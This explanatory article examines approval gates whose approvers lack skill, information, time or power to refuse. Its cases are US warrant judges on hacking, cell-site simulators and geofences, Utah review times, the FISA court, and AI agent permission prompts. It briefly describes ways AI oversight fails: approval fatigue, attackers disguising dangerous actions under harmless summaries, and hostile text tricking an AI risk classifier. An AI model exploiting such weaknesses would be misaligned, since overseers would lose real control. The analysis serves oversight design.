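# Human approvers who refuse or cannot evaluate technical decisions, and what this means for AI oversight

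## What an approval gate does and how its approver can fall short

Many technical actions require prior approval from a particular person or body. In the United States, police generally need a judge's warrant before they search a computer, and a company needs approval from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before it sells a new medicine. Programmers who work with AI agents, systems that carry out multi-step tasks on a computer, often have to confirm a command before the agent runs it. These approvals protect people only if the approver can tell good requests from bad ones and is free to refuse the bad ones.

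In April 2013 the FBI asked Stephen Smith, a federal magistrate judge in Houston, for permission to hack a computer. Someone had broken into a local man's email and used it to reach his bank account. The FBI did not know who the thieves were or where their computer was, though its last known internet address pointed to a country in Southeast Asia. Agents wanted to secretly install software that would, over 30 days, copy stored records, report the computer's location and take photographs through its camera.

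Smith had to decide whether the software would reach only the thieves. He found the FBI's first sworn statement too vague, and an agent submitted another, which assured him that the installation method would expose only the people committing the crime but did not describe the method. In his decision for the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Texas, *In re Warrant to Search a Target Computer at Premises Unknown* (2013), Smith wrote that he still could not tell whether the computer was in a public library or an internet café, whether relatives with no part in the fraud used it, or whether someone might open the email account on a phone. He wrote that the FBI might well have good answers but had not supplied them, and he refused the warrant.

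The warrant requirement is an approval gate, a rule that a technical act may not go ahead until a person or body, called the approver, consents. Smith was the approver, and the FBI was the applicant, the party that asks for approval. In other settings, the applicant is a company or an AI system.

A gate can stop bad requests and change what applicants do before they apply. *Certified Safe* (2024), a proposal for regulating the most advanced AI models, considers a very weak gate, where the regulator accepts a company's own records with little verification. Even then, the company might test its product more, hoping for faster or more certain approval. This effect presumably fades if applicants learn that the approver is rubber-stamping, or approving requests without an examination that could have led to refusal.

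### Four deficits and their remedies

Kasneci and Kasneci (2026), in *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting*, use "fictional human oversight" for arrangements in which a reviewer is formally present but cannot in practice judge independently. The reviewer may lack expertise, evidence, time, authority or incentives. For approval gates, it is useful to distinguish four deficits: too little skill, too little information, too little time, and no real power to refuse. These look alike from outside because each results in an approval that means little, but they need different fixes.

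An approver with too little skill has the relevant facts but cannot interpret them. More documents will not help, but training can, particularly if it exposes people to the kinds of error they will later have to spot, as *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) suggests. A technical expert can also help by advising the approver on what a request means, without deciding it.

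Smith's difficulty was mainly a lack of information. The application did not explain the installation method, so a software engineer in his position would not have known it either. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), a framework for human oversight, draws a similar distinction between whether the signs of trouble are accessible, observable and timely and whether the overseer is able to notice them. If the signs are missing, the applicant can be required to produce them, or someone can be allowed to inspect the technology directly. Smith did not need technical training to find one of the application's flaws. In it, an FBI agent swore that no method other than the camera was likely to work, but the same agent had sworn in a parallel request for the email provider's records that those records would probably reveal who and where the account's users were.

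One deficit can make another harder to notice, though. An approver with little skill may not know which information is missing and so never ask for it.

Time is the simplest of the four and perhaps the easiest to overlook. *Unwarranted Warrants?* (de Figueiredo, 2025) found a median review time of three minutes across more than 33,000 warrant applications in Utah. Judges opened, reviewed and approved one warrant in ten within sixty seconds. Training in computer forensics would do little for a judge who does not read past the first page. Fewer requests, a minimum review time for each serious one, or a filter that leaves only the doubtful cases for the approver would help more.

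An approver may also understand a request fully but be unable to stop it. Sterz and colleagues make "causal power" one of their four conditions for effective oversight, and they warn of "pseudo-options", which only seem to make a difference, such as a stop button that does not work. They distinguish these from options that are real but unattractive, which probably cause much of the trouble in institutions. They point out that overseers who must file a report each time they override a machine may let a bad output pass, and that a hiring manager who is also responsible for fairness has two conflicting jobs. Advice and training leave such an approver better informed but no more able to stop a request. The remedies are formal authority, protection for people who use it, and conditions fixed in advance under which a release must stop, which Kasneci and Kasneci recommend for AI systems in deployment.

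### Four ways of not approving

An approver who does not say yes may be doing any of four things, and the applicant needs to know which.

An approver refuses a request on the merits when they understand it and find it unacceptable. Smith's order contains one such refusal. The federal rule that the FBI relied on allowed a magistrate to authorise a search only of property inside the court's district, and the FBI admitted that it did not know where the computer was, so more detail about the software would not have solved the problem.

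On the question of innocent users, by contrast, Smith refused because he could not assess the request. This kind of refusal leaves open whether the act is acceptable and lets the applicant come back with more information. *FDA Action on Applications and Abbreviated Applications*, part of the US rules on new drugs in the eCFR, sets separate procedures for the two kinds of refusal. Within 60 days of receiving an application, the FDA decides whether it is complete enough to review. If it isn't, the agency may refuse to file it but must give its reasons. An application that passes this check gets a full review, after which the FDA either approves it or sends a "complete response letter" explaining what prevents approval. An applicant who disagrees that its application is incomplete can ask for a conference and then insist on a review of the application as it stands.

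An approver can also pass the decision on. Escalation means sending a request that the approver cannot judge to someone with more skill or authority. In a scientific dispute over a drug, applicants can ask for meetings at successively higher levels of the FDA, and the agency may refer major questions to a standing committee for recommendations. Delegation means handing all or part of the decision to another person, body or machine, often as a standing arrangement. The AI company Anthropic uses both in its programming agent, Claude Code. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an automated check that decides on the agent's actions in place of the user and returns decisions to the user after blocking three actions in a row or twenty in a session.

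Conditional approval falls between consent and refusal. The approver consents but limits the scope, duration or data, or requires a later report. The FDA, for example, will approve a drug whose draft label has only minor faults if the company corrects the label exactly as directed.

Finally, the approver may not answer, in which case a default rule determines the outcome. One agency can have opposite defaults. A company may not market a new drug until the FDA approves it, but it can begin testing an experimental drug on people if the agency does not respond. Under the regulation reproduced in FindLaw's *General requirements for use of an investigational new drug*, the application for a trial takes effect 30 days after the FDA receives it unless the agency orders a hold.

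Most legal systems treat an official's silence as consent in some cases and as refusal in others, according to ACA-Europe, an association of European administrative courts. Supporters of silence as consent argue that slow officials should not be able to block people indefinitely, and the European Union's Services Directive of 2006 adopted that default for many business licences. In *Silence is Golden?*, de Graaf and Hoogstra (2013) set out the objection that lawmakers created the licence to protect some public interest, and a tacit grant gives it out without anyone having considered that interest. Treating silence as refusal keeps that protection and gives the applicant a decision to challenge in court. Spain adopted silence as consent as its general rule in the 1990s, but de Graaf and Hoogstra report so many exceptions that silence more often meant refusal.

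Designers of AI agents face the same choice. OpenClaw's *exec approvals*, part of the documentation for an AI agent, describes a setting for when a command needs approval but no approver can be reached. The user can block the command, allow it only if it is on a list, or allow everything; the default is to block it. AWS's *AGENTSEC04-BP02 Human-in-the-loop for critical decisions*, guidance from Amazon's cloud computing business, recommends sending unanswered requests to a second reviewer or to a safe fallback, typically a block. The choice matters most when the approver has too little time, because a backlog lets harmful requests through if silence counts as approval and delays harmless ones if it counts as refusal.

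### What an approval rate leaves out

Two rates describe how well a gate separates acceptable requests from unacceptable ones. The catch rate is the share of unacceptable requests that the approver refuses, and the false-refusal rate is the share of acceptable requests they refuse. Research on oversight often calls these the hit rate and the false-alarm rate, as in *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), a study of language models that check other systems' recommendations.

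Organisations more often publish a third number, the share of requests approved, but it is a poor guide to how well a gate works. In an invented example, 1,000 requests arrive and 20 are harmful. The approver at Gate A examines the requests, catches 80% of the harmful ones and wrongly refuses 1% of the rest. At Gate B nobody reads anything, and 2.6% of all requests are refused at random.

| Average result per 1,000 requests | Gate A | Gate B |
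|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests refused, of 20 | 16 | 0.5 |
| Acceptable requests refused, of 980 | 9.8 | 25.5 |
| Approval rate | 97.4% | 97.4% |

Gate A lets 4 harmful requests through and Gate B lets through between 19 and 20, yet their approval rates are the same to a tenth of a percentage point. If *h* is the harmful share of requests, *c* the catch rate and *f* the false refusal rate, then

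approval rate = 1 − [*hc* + (1 − *h*)*f*].

Many combinations of the three unknowns give the same result. A perfect approver who received 26 harmful requests in 1,000 would also approve 97.4%. Judges in Utah eventually approve 98% of warrant applications, and users of Claude Code approve 97% of the agent's permission prompts. Either rate could therefore result from careful review of mostly good requests or from hardly any review.

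The catch rate is not enough by itself either. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (2026) observes that an approver who rejected everything would catch every error. Researchers therefore often combine the two rates into a measure of sensitivity, *d′*, which is the difference between the rates after each is converted into a position on the normal curve. Gate A scores about 3.2 and Gate B scores zero. *Beyond Accuracy* adds the stricter test of whether a reviewer who rejects a faulty item also names the actual fault, since a generally suspicious reviewer will catch some errors by accident.

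A small model in *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* shows how the deficits feed into the catch rate. It holds the false refusal rate fixed and makes the chance of catching an error depend on the precision of the checker's evidence:

precision = *I*₀ + *NK* + *G*.

Here *I*₀ is the evidence available at the start, *K* is the human's skill at the task, *N* is the number of inspection steps (very roughly, time) and *G* is the contribution of an automated checker. Skill and steps are multiplied, so extra time doesn't help someone with no relevant skill. The starting evidence counts regardless of the reader's skill. In this model, halving the precision behind Gate A would cut its catch rate from 80% to about 47%, with false refusals still at 1%. The formula omits the power to refuse because the model assumes that a checker who detects an error can reject it.

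An approver's catch rate can also vary. People miss a larger share of what they are looking for when it is rare, a pattern that *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026) calls the prevalence effect. This should be a concern for the invented gates, where only 2% of requests are harmful. Adding a second reviewer only partly helps, because people who see the same stream of mostly harmless cases tend to make the same mistakes. An organisation can measure its catch rate by planting requests it knows are bad and counting how many the approver stops. Kasneci and Kasneci include the detection of such planted errors among the indicators they propose for real review, along with the average time spent on each case.

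### Why AI oversight makes the problem harder

These weaknesses predate AI, but AI agents make several of them worse at once. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) write in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that an agent produces actions and intermediate results faster than its user can meaningfully review them. Using several agents increases the volume further, and *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) warns that reviewers can be overwhelmed long before any visible failure reveals it. According to Anthropic, permission prompts require programmers to make dozens or hundreds of important security decisions a day, often in the middle of other work. People who face that many requests stop reading them closely. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) reports that both Anthropic and Perplexity, another AI company, have named this "approval fatigue"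 as a core vulnerability. It also cites work at Google DeepMind that anticipates attackers who deliberately tire the approver or present a dangerous action under a harmless-looking summary.

The approver may also lack the necessary skill. Judging each step properly requires expertise in the task, but people use agents partly for tasks they could not do themselves. Mitchell and colleagues give the example of an experienced developer who has an agent write code in an unfamiliar programming language. They also argue that long use of automation weakens the skills that oversight requires, so even a competent approver may become less competent.

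One response is to delegate some of the approving to another machine. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) expects human oversight to be too expensive for every action of very powerful models, and describes cheaper AI systems that would judge most of them. AWS, however, advises against relying on a language model to sort requests by risk if it reads the same untrusted material as the request, because hostile text could cause it to classify the request as harmless. A human who keeps the final say is also exposed to automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. Sterz and colleagues note that this bias grows stronger when the machine is usually right, since it is then reasonable for people to turn their attention elsewhere.

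## Magistrates asked to approve phone-tracking devices

Search warrants are among the oldest approval gates still in use. The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution requires probable cause for a warrant, roughly a fair probability that the search will turn up evidence of a crime. The warrant must also describe the place to search and the things to seize (the particularity rule). In the federal courts, the approver is usually a magistrate judge, who handles much of the early work in criminal cases. The judge hears only from the applicant (an ex parte procedure), because a suspect who knew of the search could hide the evidence. A judge who does not understand a new surveillance technique can therefore normally ask only the people who want to use it.

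### How a cell-site simulator works

A cell-site simulator, often called a stingray after one of its brand names, imitates a mobile phone tower. Phones select its signal over those of real towers nearby, connect to it, and transmit an identifying number called the International Mobile Subscriber Identity (IMSI). A phone only has to be switched on for this to happen. The signals pass through walls, so phones inside homes respond too. Because the simulator has no link to the phone network, it may interrupt service for people nearby.

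Police can use the device to locate a known phone or to identify an unknown one, as Beth Jantz, a magistrate judge in Chicago, explained in *In re: Warrant Application for Use of a Canvassing Cell-Site Simulator* (2023). To locate a phone, officers must already know its IMSI. The simulator picks that number out of the replies and measures the strength and direction of the phone's signal. Identifying an unknown phone, called canvassing, helps when suspects keep changing phones. Officers record the IMSI of every phone that responds at a place where they believe the suspect is, then repeat this at another time and place and look for a number that appears repeatedly. They can then subpoena the phone company for the subscriber's name, address and telephone number.

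Both uses reach bystanders' phones, but canvassing only works if officers keep the bystanders' numbers long enough to compare them.

For years, federal agents often used cell-site simulators under a pen register order instead of a warrant. A pen register records the numbers dialed from a phone. A judge must grant the order if a government lawyer certifies that the information is likely to be relevant to a criminal investigation. The judge does not decide whether there is probable cause.

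### What agents left out of their applications

Some of the judges who signed these orders did not know that the orders covered a device that simulates a cell tower. *DOJ Emails Show Feds Were Less Than "Explicit" With Judges* (Lye, 2013) describes a May 2011 email that a lawyer for the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) obtained through a lawsuit. Someone in the federal prosecutors' office for Northern California had sent it to colleagues. The office had been talking to its magistrate judges, who doubted that a pen register order could authorise the device. The writer had since learned that many agents were still using it although "the pen register application does not make that explicit", and urged prosecutors to be consistent and forthright with the judges.

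Lye reads the email as proof of a widespread practice of withholding information from judges. She was about to ask an Arizona court, on behalf of the ACLU, to exclude evidence from a simulator in the case of Daniel Rigmaiden. Agents in that case had used the device about three years before the email without telling the magistrate judge. The email by itself proves less than she claims, since it concerns one office, does not count the applications and comes from someone trying to correct the problem. Her reading is more plausible in light of the Arizona hearing, where the government's lawyer said that use of the devices was "a very common practice" and that in many parts of the country the FBI obtained permission through trap and trace orders. The government argued that the agents had at most made an innocent mistake with a relatively new technology, and the court later declined to exclude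 the evidence.

These approvers did not know what act they were approving, and secrecy agreements made it hard for judges to find out more. Until about 2020, the Harris Corporation made most of the simulators that US police used, and it required agencies to sign non-disclosure agreements before they could have one. *In the Matter of the Application of the United States of America* (Johnston, 2015) cites press reports that prosecutors offered defendants unusually good plea deals to avoid revealing how the device worked. A plea deal ends the case before a trial judge can examine the search, so the agreements kept information from later courts as well as from the first approver.

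### Two judges who looked for answers

In 2012 Brian Owsley, a magistrate judge in the Southern District of Texas, refused an application to use a cell-site simulator under the pen register law, holding that agents needed a warrant. He also objected that the application did not explain the technology or say what the government would do with data collected from innocent people. Stephen Smith, who refused the FBI's hacking warrant the following year, sat in the same district.

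In 2015, Iain Johnston, a magistrate judge in northern Illinois, received an application to use a cell-site simulator. The target was a suspected drug dealer who regularly threw away his phone and bought another under a false name. Johnston's opinion is unusual because he describes how he tried to educate himself about the technology.

Johnston could ask the prosecutor or the agent, but found them "tight lipped", probably because of the non-disclosure agreements. He did not trust what he found on the internet, least of all on Wikipedia. Law review articles were useful but often relied on the same websites. There were very few court decisions, and some of those took their facts about the device from newspapers. After considerable work, the best source he found was the *Electronic Surveillance Manual* of 2005, which was ten years old and came from the Justice Department, the applicant's own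 department. He thought every judge should read it before ruling on such an application. He also checked what he had learned with a friend, Kurt Schmid, who had directed a federal anti-drug programme in Chicago.

Johnston granted the application with three conditions:

- Agents had to make reasonable efforts not to capture other people's phones. They had to direct the signal where they could and avoid places and times with large crowds, such as an ice hockey game.
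- They had to destroy all data except the target's within 48 hours of capturing it, and send the court proof when they returned the warrant.
- They could not use any of the data beyond what they needed to identify the target's phone.

Johnston wrote that these requirements had not so far interfered with effective law enforcement, but they had gaps that more technical knowledge might have closed. He based the 48-hour deadline on other legal deadlines, such as the one for a judge to review an arrest, and not on anything about the device. Canvassing depends on comparing lists, so on a strict reading agents have to finish all their comparisons within two days of the first capture, before they lose the first list. Johnston also believed that an operator could point the simulator with a directional antenna. In 2022 the government told Jantz that a simulator in canvassing mode "cannot be aimed".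 The two statements may describe different models, but a judge cannot easily find out.

The law had also become more favourable to a careful judge. In September 2015, two months before Johnston wrote, the Justice Department had adopted a policy requiring its agents to get a search warrant to use a simulator in most circumstances. Nobody disputed that the government needed and had probable cause in Johnston's case, so he could concentrate on the bystanders.

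### The Chicago refusal, step by step

On 28 July 2022 the government asked Jantz for permission to canvass for a suspect's phone in Chicago for up to 30 days. Agents would use the simulator in the "surrounding area" of the suspect's home and of other places where they had seen the suspect or tracked another of the suspect's phones. Jantz refused the next day.

The government returned in late August and proposed limits that another judge of the same court had just accepted in a drug case. Agents would use the simulator only within a quarter of a mile of the suspect's home, or of places where officers could see the suspect or had seen them in the past 30 days. They would investigate a number further only after it had appeared at several locations, or several times at one. Once they had identified the suspect's phone, they would stop collecting data and delete everyone else's.

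On 1 September Jantz asked the government how large an area the simulator covers and how many phone users that area would contain. She also asked what the government had to show probable cause for, how the application met the particularity rule, and what would limit the investigators' discretion. She invited the Federal Defender Program, whose lawyers represent people who cannot afford their own, to respond as amicus curiae, a non-party that gives the court arguments or information. To protect the investigation, she had the government send the defenders a redacted application and told them to assume that the suspect lived in Chicago.

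The government replied that it could not say how large the area would be or how many phones it would contain. Both depended on the weather, network traffic, the distance to real towers and the operator's settings. It added that the simulator might capture as many phones from a quarter of a mile away as from a mile.

The defenders supplied a useful number. They cited a study of phone towers in Milwaukee and Seattle, which found a median range of 1,303 metres, or about 0.8 miles. A simulator has to outcompete such towers, so Jantz inferred that its reach must be similar or slightly greater. She then made a rough estimate from Chicago's average population density of 12,059.8 people per square mile:

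people within range = π*r*² × 12,059.8.

With a range of one mile, the simulator covers about 3.14 square miles and more than 37,000 people. At a quarter of a mile, it covers about 0.2 square miles and more than 2,000 people. The area grows with the square of the range, so quadrupling the range multiplies the number of people by sixteen. The estimate assumes that nearly everyone carries a phone and stays close to home. Jantz thought it might be too low, because the agents could follow the suspect into the city centre during working hours.

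This calculation showed the weakness of the quarter-mile limit, which restricted where the simulator could be used but not how far its signal could reach. She concluded that the request was too broad even if the signal reached only a quarter of a mile, because most of the phones would still belong to people with no connection to the crime.

She found that the other safeguards also failed. Agents could investigate a number that appeared several times at one location, but if that location was the suspect's home, every neighbour's phone would do the same. A number that appeared at different locations was better evidence if the locations were far enough apart, but the application set no minimum distance. By her method, two sites half a mile apart, each with a one-mile range, would have about 26,000 residents in common. The promise to delete data took effect when agents decided that they had found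 the right phone, and the application gave no objective test for that decision.

Jantz held that the government must show probable cause to expect evidence in a particular place. The defenders had argued that it needed probable cause for each phone whose data it would collect. She disagreed because a lawful search of a house also exposes the belongings of innocent people who live there. She also rejected the government's standard because it would have allowed a search anywhere in the district as long as the suspect's phone was probably somewhere in it.

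Jantz refused the revised application on 1 February 2023, about six months after the first one. Her opinion leaves the government several ways to try again. It could use the simulator in a rural area, or at sites too far apart for their coverage to overlap. She could also imagine approving a warrant with a two-step procedure, which the defenders had pointed to in earlier cases. Agents would first collect the anonymous numbers, and would then have to return to the judge and show probable cause before they kept a number or learned whose it was.

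### Chatrie and the missing second gate

The most important recent case began in May 2019, when a man robbed a credit union in Midlothian, Virginia, of $195,000. Witnesses and cameras showed that he had apparently been talking on a phone, but the police had no suspect. They applied for a geofence warrant, which orders a company to hand over location data for every phone inside a chosen area at a chosen time. A Virginia magistrate approved it, with no second review.

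The U.S. Supreme Court's *Chatrie v. United States* (2026) describes the three steps of the search. Google first gave the police anonymous data on 19 users who had been within 150 metres of the credit union during the hour around the robbery. Officers chose nine of them, and Google supplied their movements over two hours, including outside the 150-metre circle. The officers then chose three, one of whom was Okello Chatrie, and Google named them. His lawyers pointed out in their *Petition for Writ of Certiorari* (2025) that the police made the second and third requests without seeking another warrant. The magistrate had approved the procedure in advance, leaving the officers to decide whose data to examine and whose name to learn.

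Virginia does not require its magistrates to be lawyers. The constitutional test, from a 1972 Supreme Court decision that de Figueiredo cites in the Utah warrant study, requires an approver to be neutral and detached and able to determine whether probable cause exists. It does not mention technical knowledge. Lack of information was probably less of a problem here than in the early simulator cases, because the application described both Google's data and the three steps.

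Judges with far more time and legal training disagreed about whether the approval was right. In the trial court's ruling in *United States v. Chatrie*, Lauck (2022) found that the warrant lacked probable cause specific to the people whose data it covered. She admitted the evidence anyway, under a rule that protects police who rely on a defective warrant in good faith. An appeals panel then held that there had been no search, because Chatrie had voluntarily exposed his data to Google. The full appeals court reheard the case and split seven to seven on that question.

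On 29 June 2026 the Supreme Court held that the police had conducted a search. It reasoned that people have a reasonable expectation of privacy in their phone's location data, even if the police take only a short stretch of it and get it from a company. The Court did not decide whether the warrant, which the magistrate had signed seven years earlier, was valid. It left the appeals court to determine whether each of the three steps met the probable cause and particularity requirements, and whether the good-faith rule still allows the evidence to be used.

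Google received its first geofence warrant in 2016, 982 in 2018 and more than 11,000 in 2020. In July 2025 it moved users' location data onto their own devices, and it says it can no longer answer such warrants. When the Supreme Court later ruled that these requests were searches, Google, the main source of the data, had already stopped providing it.

Because review is slow and uncertain, approvers also seldom learn from their errors. De Figueiredo cites an older study of 7,500 criminal cases, which found that defendants challenged physical evidence in fewer than 5% of cases and succeeded in 0.69%. A trial judge other than the approver usually hears the challenge, and the approver may never learn the result.

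Other magistrate judges have refused to approve a related technique, the tower dump, in which a phone company hands over its records of every device that connected to a tower during a certain period. In February 2025 Andrew Harris, a magistrate judge in the Southern District of Mississippi, refused four applications for tower dumps. He relied heavily on a 2024 decision in which the federal appeals court for his region held that geofence warrants are general warrants. General warrants let officials search more or less where they please, and the Fourth Amendment forbids them. A reviewing court upheld his refusals on 5 August 2026.

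### Did the judges understand more, or did the law change?

The judges needed less technical understanding to refuse these applications than one might expect. Jantz never learned which model of simulator the agents would use or what its range was. She had to know that a canvassing simulator records every phone it reaches and that it has a long range. She could then multiply an area by a population density. Her position differed from that of most approvers mainly in that she had someone to argue against the government and took several months to decide.

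Judges who understood the device still reached different answers. The colleague whose limits the government copied also knew that canvassing picks up bystanders' phones, and granted the warrant in August 2022 after the government accepted the limits. Jantz agreed with much of that opinion, but the two differed on whether the limits were strict enough, which is a question about the Fourth Amendment more than about radio.

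Changes in the law explain much of the timing. However well judges understood the device, they had almost no legal ground for refusing a pen register application unless they held, as Owsley did, that the pen register law did not apply. The Justice Department's 2015 policy brought most federal applications under the stricter rules for warrants. In 2018 the Supreme Court held in *Carpenter v. United States* that police conduct a search when they obtain a person's past location records from a phone company. Judges then began to write opinions on geofences, and Jantz borrowed her tests from them. In one of those opinions, from 2020, her own court refused a geofence with a radius of only 100 metres, for three periods of 45 minutes. In Mississippi, the appeals court had resolved most of the legal questions in its decision on geofences before the tower-dump applications reached Harris.

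But these rules would have been little use to a judge who took the quarter-mile limit at face value, or who thought the application concerned a list of dialled numbers. The refusals depended on both the law, which gave judges the power to refuse, and technical understanding, which let them see when a request called for refusal. The evidence for this is a handful of published opinions. Judges who approve an application rarely explain why, and many applications stay under seal, so nobody can say how often a well-informed judge approves.

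The power to refuse was also less secure than it looked. The government told Jantz that the law did not require a warrant for the simulator and that it had applied "out of an abundance of caution" and in line with department policy, which a later administration could change. One of its arguments was that a simulator reveals only where someone is at a single moment. The Supreme Court has since rejected a similar argument about short periods of location data in *Chatrie*, which weakens the government's position, but that case was about company records, not simulators.

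### Three minutes in Utah

Jantz's six months were exceptional. The best evidence on ordinary review comes from Utah, where officers submit nearly all warrant applications through an electronic system that records, to the second, when a judge opens and decides each one. De Figueiredo and two co-authors obtained these records for 33,465 applications that more than 3,200 officers submitted to nearly 120 judges between March 2017 and January 2020. The researchers also had the text of the approved applications, but not of those that judges denied or officers withdrew.

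| Outcome | Applications | Median review time (min:sec) | Mean review time, excluding 17 extreme cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approved | 29,817 | 2:50 | 6:47 |
| Denied | 2,195 | 6:54 | 20:51 |
| Withdrawn | 1,453 | 6:32 | 38:04 |
| All | 33,465 | 3:03 | 9:03 |

Judges approved over 93% of applications on first submission, and 98% when resubmissions are included. Reviews were already short before the electronic system. A study that observed 84 warrant proceedings in the 1980s found a median time of two minutes and twelve seconds.

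About a fifth of the approved warrants were simple ones involving drunk driving, where officers typically want a blood sample before the alcohol disappears and the forms hardly vary. Excluding these raises the median approval time by only 21 seconds, to 3 minutes 11 seconds. Removing applications that closely resembled others did not increase it at all.

The researchers conclude that judges skimmed or did not finish at least half of the applications they approved. This is probably right for the full text, since the median application is 979 words long and takes about four minutes to read at the average adult speed of 238 words a minute. But half of a typical application is standard wording, the officer's qualifications and similar material. The median factual part is 465 words, which takes just under two minutes to read. A judge who went straight to the facts could therefore read them within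 the median approval time, with less than a minute left to think about them and issue the warrant. This is much less plausible for the one approval in ten that took less than a minute.

The study's other main sign of shallow reading is that an application's length had almost no correlation with the time a judge spent on it (*r* = 0.069). This is weaker evidence than it appears, because a few applications that judges left open for hours can hide the pattern in the rest. Length did have a statistically significant relationship with review time after controlling for other factors.

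Judges in the same district differed by as much as 15 or 20 percentage points in how often they approved applications, and some took seven times as long as others. Utah assigns warrants by shift, so judges in one district should see roughly similar applications over time. The gaps therefore suggest that the outcome depends partly on who is on duty. The researchers also read a random sample of approved applications and found some that were unconstitutionally vague, relied on uncorroborated evidence or contained important errors that the judge had missed. Judges therefore don't catch every flawed application, but nobody knows how many of the 33,465 applications deserved refusal, so the share they catch can't be calculated.

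The Utah judiciary disputes the findings. In a statement to KSL NewsRadio (*Researchers question time spent approving search warrants. Utah Judiciary disagrees with conclusions*, 2026), it said that it had pointed out inaccurate data and problems with the method almost a year before publication, and that the researchers had chosen not to make its corrections. It also said its own data show that judges spend an average of about 12 minutes on each warrant.

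The judiciary's average of 12 minutes is compatible with a median of three. For example, if nine reviews take three minutes each and a tenth takes 93, the median is three minutes and the mean is 12. The judiciary's figure falls between the study's own means of about nine minutes without the 17 most extreme cases and almost 23 minutes with them. The longest recorded review lasted about 126 days, presumably because someone left an application open. The Salt Lake Tribune (2018) likewise reported an average of about eight minutes for an earlier year of Utah warrants, although judges approved nearly 60% of them in less than three. To rebut the study, the judiciary would have to publish its own median or show which records are wrong.

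Some judges told the researchers that the software had kicked them out in the middle of a review, which could have restarted the clock and made the review look shorter. The researchers found no sign of this, but they admit that their version of the data might not show it. Other errors make reviews look longer, since the clock keeps running while a judge takes a phone call or leaves the desk.

Lack of time is an obvious explanation for the quick approvals, and Utah judges do complain about it. KSL NewsRadio reported the resignation of Kasey Wright, a judge who called his workload unsustainable and wrote that many of his colleagues have well over a thousand cases. The number of warrants alone does not seem unmanageable. In 2019 officers submitted about 37 a day across eight judicial districts, or fewer than five per district on average, though the district that includes Salt Lake City must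 receive many more. At fifteen minutes each, the average district's warrants would take a little over an hour a day. But applications arrive at all hours, and the judge on duty also handles arrest warrants, bail decisions and protective orders.

The system's design also makes approval easier. Judges must give a reason to deny an application, but they can approve one by sending back a warrant that the software has mostly filled in. This may account for some of the extra four minutes that judges spend on denials. The researchers suggest another explanation, that judges expect to approve and slow down only when something looks wrong. In principle, denials could be quicker, since a judge can refuse a warrant over one missing element but must find every element present to approve it. The Libertas Institute, a libertarian-leaning think tank in Utah, has proposed that judges also explain in writing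 why they approve a warrant (The Salt Lake Tribune, 2019). That would make the effort of approving and denying more equal and give later courts an explanation to examine, although a hurried judge could paste in the same one every time.

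## The FISA court and surveillance systems it could not inspect

The magistrates who ruled on cell-site simulators struggled to learn about a single device, while the judges of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court rule on data systems that run across whole agencies. Almost everything written about those systems is secret. Congress created the court in 1978, in the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA), to approve the surveillance of suspected foreign agents and terrorists inside the United States. The Chief Justice appoints its eleven judges for up to seven years from among federal trial judges, who keep their ordinary caseload while they serve.

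A FISA court judge normally hears only from the government, as a magistrate does with a search warrant. But a defendant can in principle challenge an ordinary warrant at trial, whereas most people under FISA surveillance never find out about it, so nobody outside the government is likely to notice a mistake.

The court's own staff lawyers read a draft of most applications about a week before the final version and tell the government about any problems. This partly explains why the court refused only 11 of almost 34,000 applications from 1979 to 2012, a record that critics often cite. In October 2013 Reggie Walton, then the court's presiding judge, told the Senate Judiciary Committee that 24.4% of the matters submitted over the previous three months had changed substantively because of the court's questions.

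The FISA court's staff lawyers can notice when an application is vague or when its facts don't support its conclusion, but they can't tell whether it describes a computer system correctly. Reggie Walton, then the court's presiding judge, told The Washington Post in 2013 that the court had to rely on the accuracy of what the government told it and could not investigate violations.

### Approving a target and approving a programme

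In a traditional FISA case, the judge decides whether there is probable cause to believe that a particular person is a foreign power or its agent and uses the phone or account in question. This resembles the decision a judge makes on an ordinary warrant application.

Section 702, which Congress added to the act in 2008, lets intelligence agencies obtain the messages and calls of foreigners abroad from American companies. Once a year, the Attorney General and the Director of National Intelligence send the court certifications that describe the kinds of intelligence they want. They also submit rules for choosing targets, for limiting what the agencies keep and share about Americans (minimisation) and for searching the collected data (querying). If the court approves, the agencies choose the targets themselves. The Congressional Research Service's *FISA Section 702 Sunset, Authorization, and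 Potential Extension* notes that the court does not have to find probable cause for any individual target. *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026) reports a government estimate of 349,823 targets in 2025.

The agencies may not target Americans under this law, but they collect the messages of Americans who communicate with a target. Much of the legal argument is about what happens to those messages afterwards.

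To approve a programme, a judge has to predict how thousands of analysts and their software will behave over the coming year. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court's *Memorandum Opinion and Order* (2025) therefore considers separately whether the rules are lawful as written and whether they are lawful as the agencies are likely to carry them out. The main evidence on the second question is the agencies' record of past violations, which the court gets largely from the agencies and the Justice Department.

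### The alert list

The court was approving programmes before Section 702. On 24 May 2006 it first authorised the National Security Agency (NSA) to collect phone companies' call records in bulk. The NSA received new records every day, which contained the numbers involved and the time and length of each call, but not what anyone said.

Nearly all the records concerned Americans whom nobody was investigating. Walton later wrote that this alone would ordinarily be enough reason to refuse. The court approved the collection because the NSA swore that it needed an archive of everyone's calls to keep track of terrorists who disguised their communications, and because the government proposed strict limits on using that archive. These limits became conditions of the approval and provided most of the protection for Americans. The most important was that analysts could search the records only with a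 phone number for which they had a "reasonable, articulable suspicion" of a link to certain terrorist groups.

The NSA broke the condition every day for more than two and a half years. Before the court's first order, the NSA had set up an "alert list" of phone numbers that interested its counterterrorism analysts. A computer compared this list with the new records as they came in and notified the analysts when it found a match. The NSA then checked whether the number met the court's standard before allowing further analysis. But comparing a number with the records was already a way of searching them, so the NSA should have checked each number first. On 15 January 2009 the list contained 17,835 numbers and other identifiers, and only 1,935 of them, about 11%, had met the standard.

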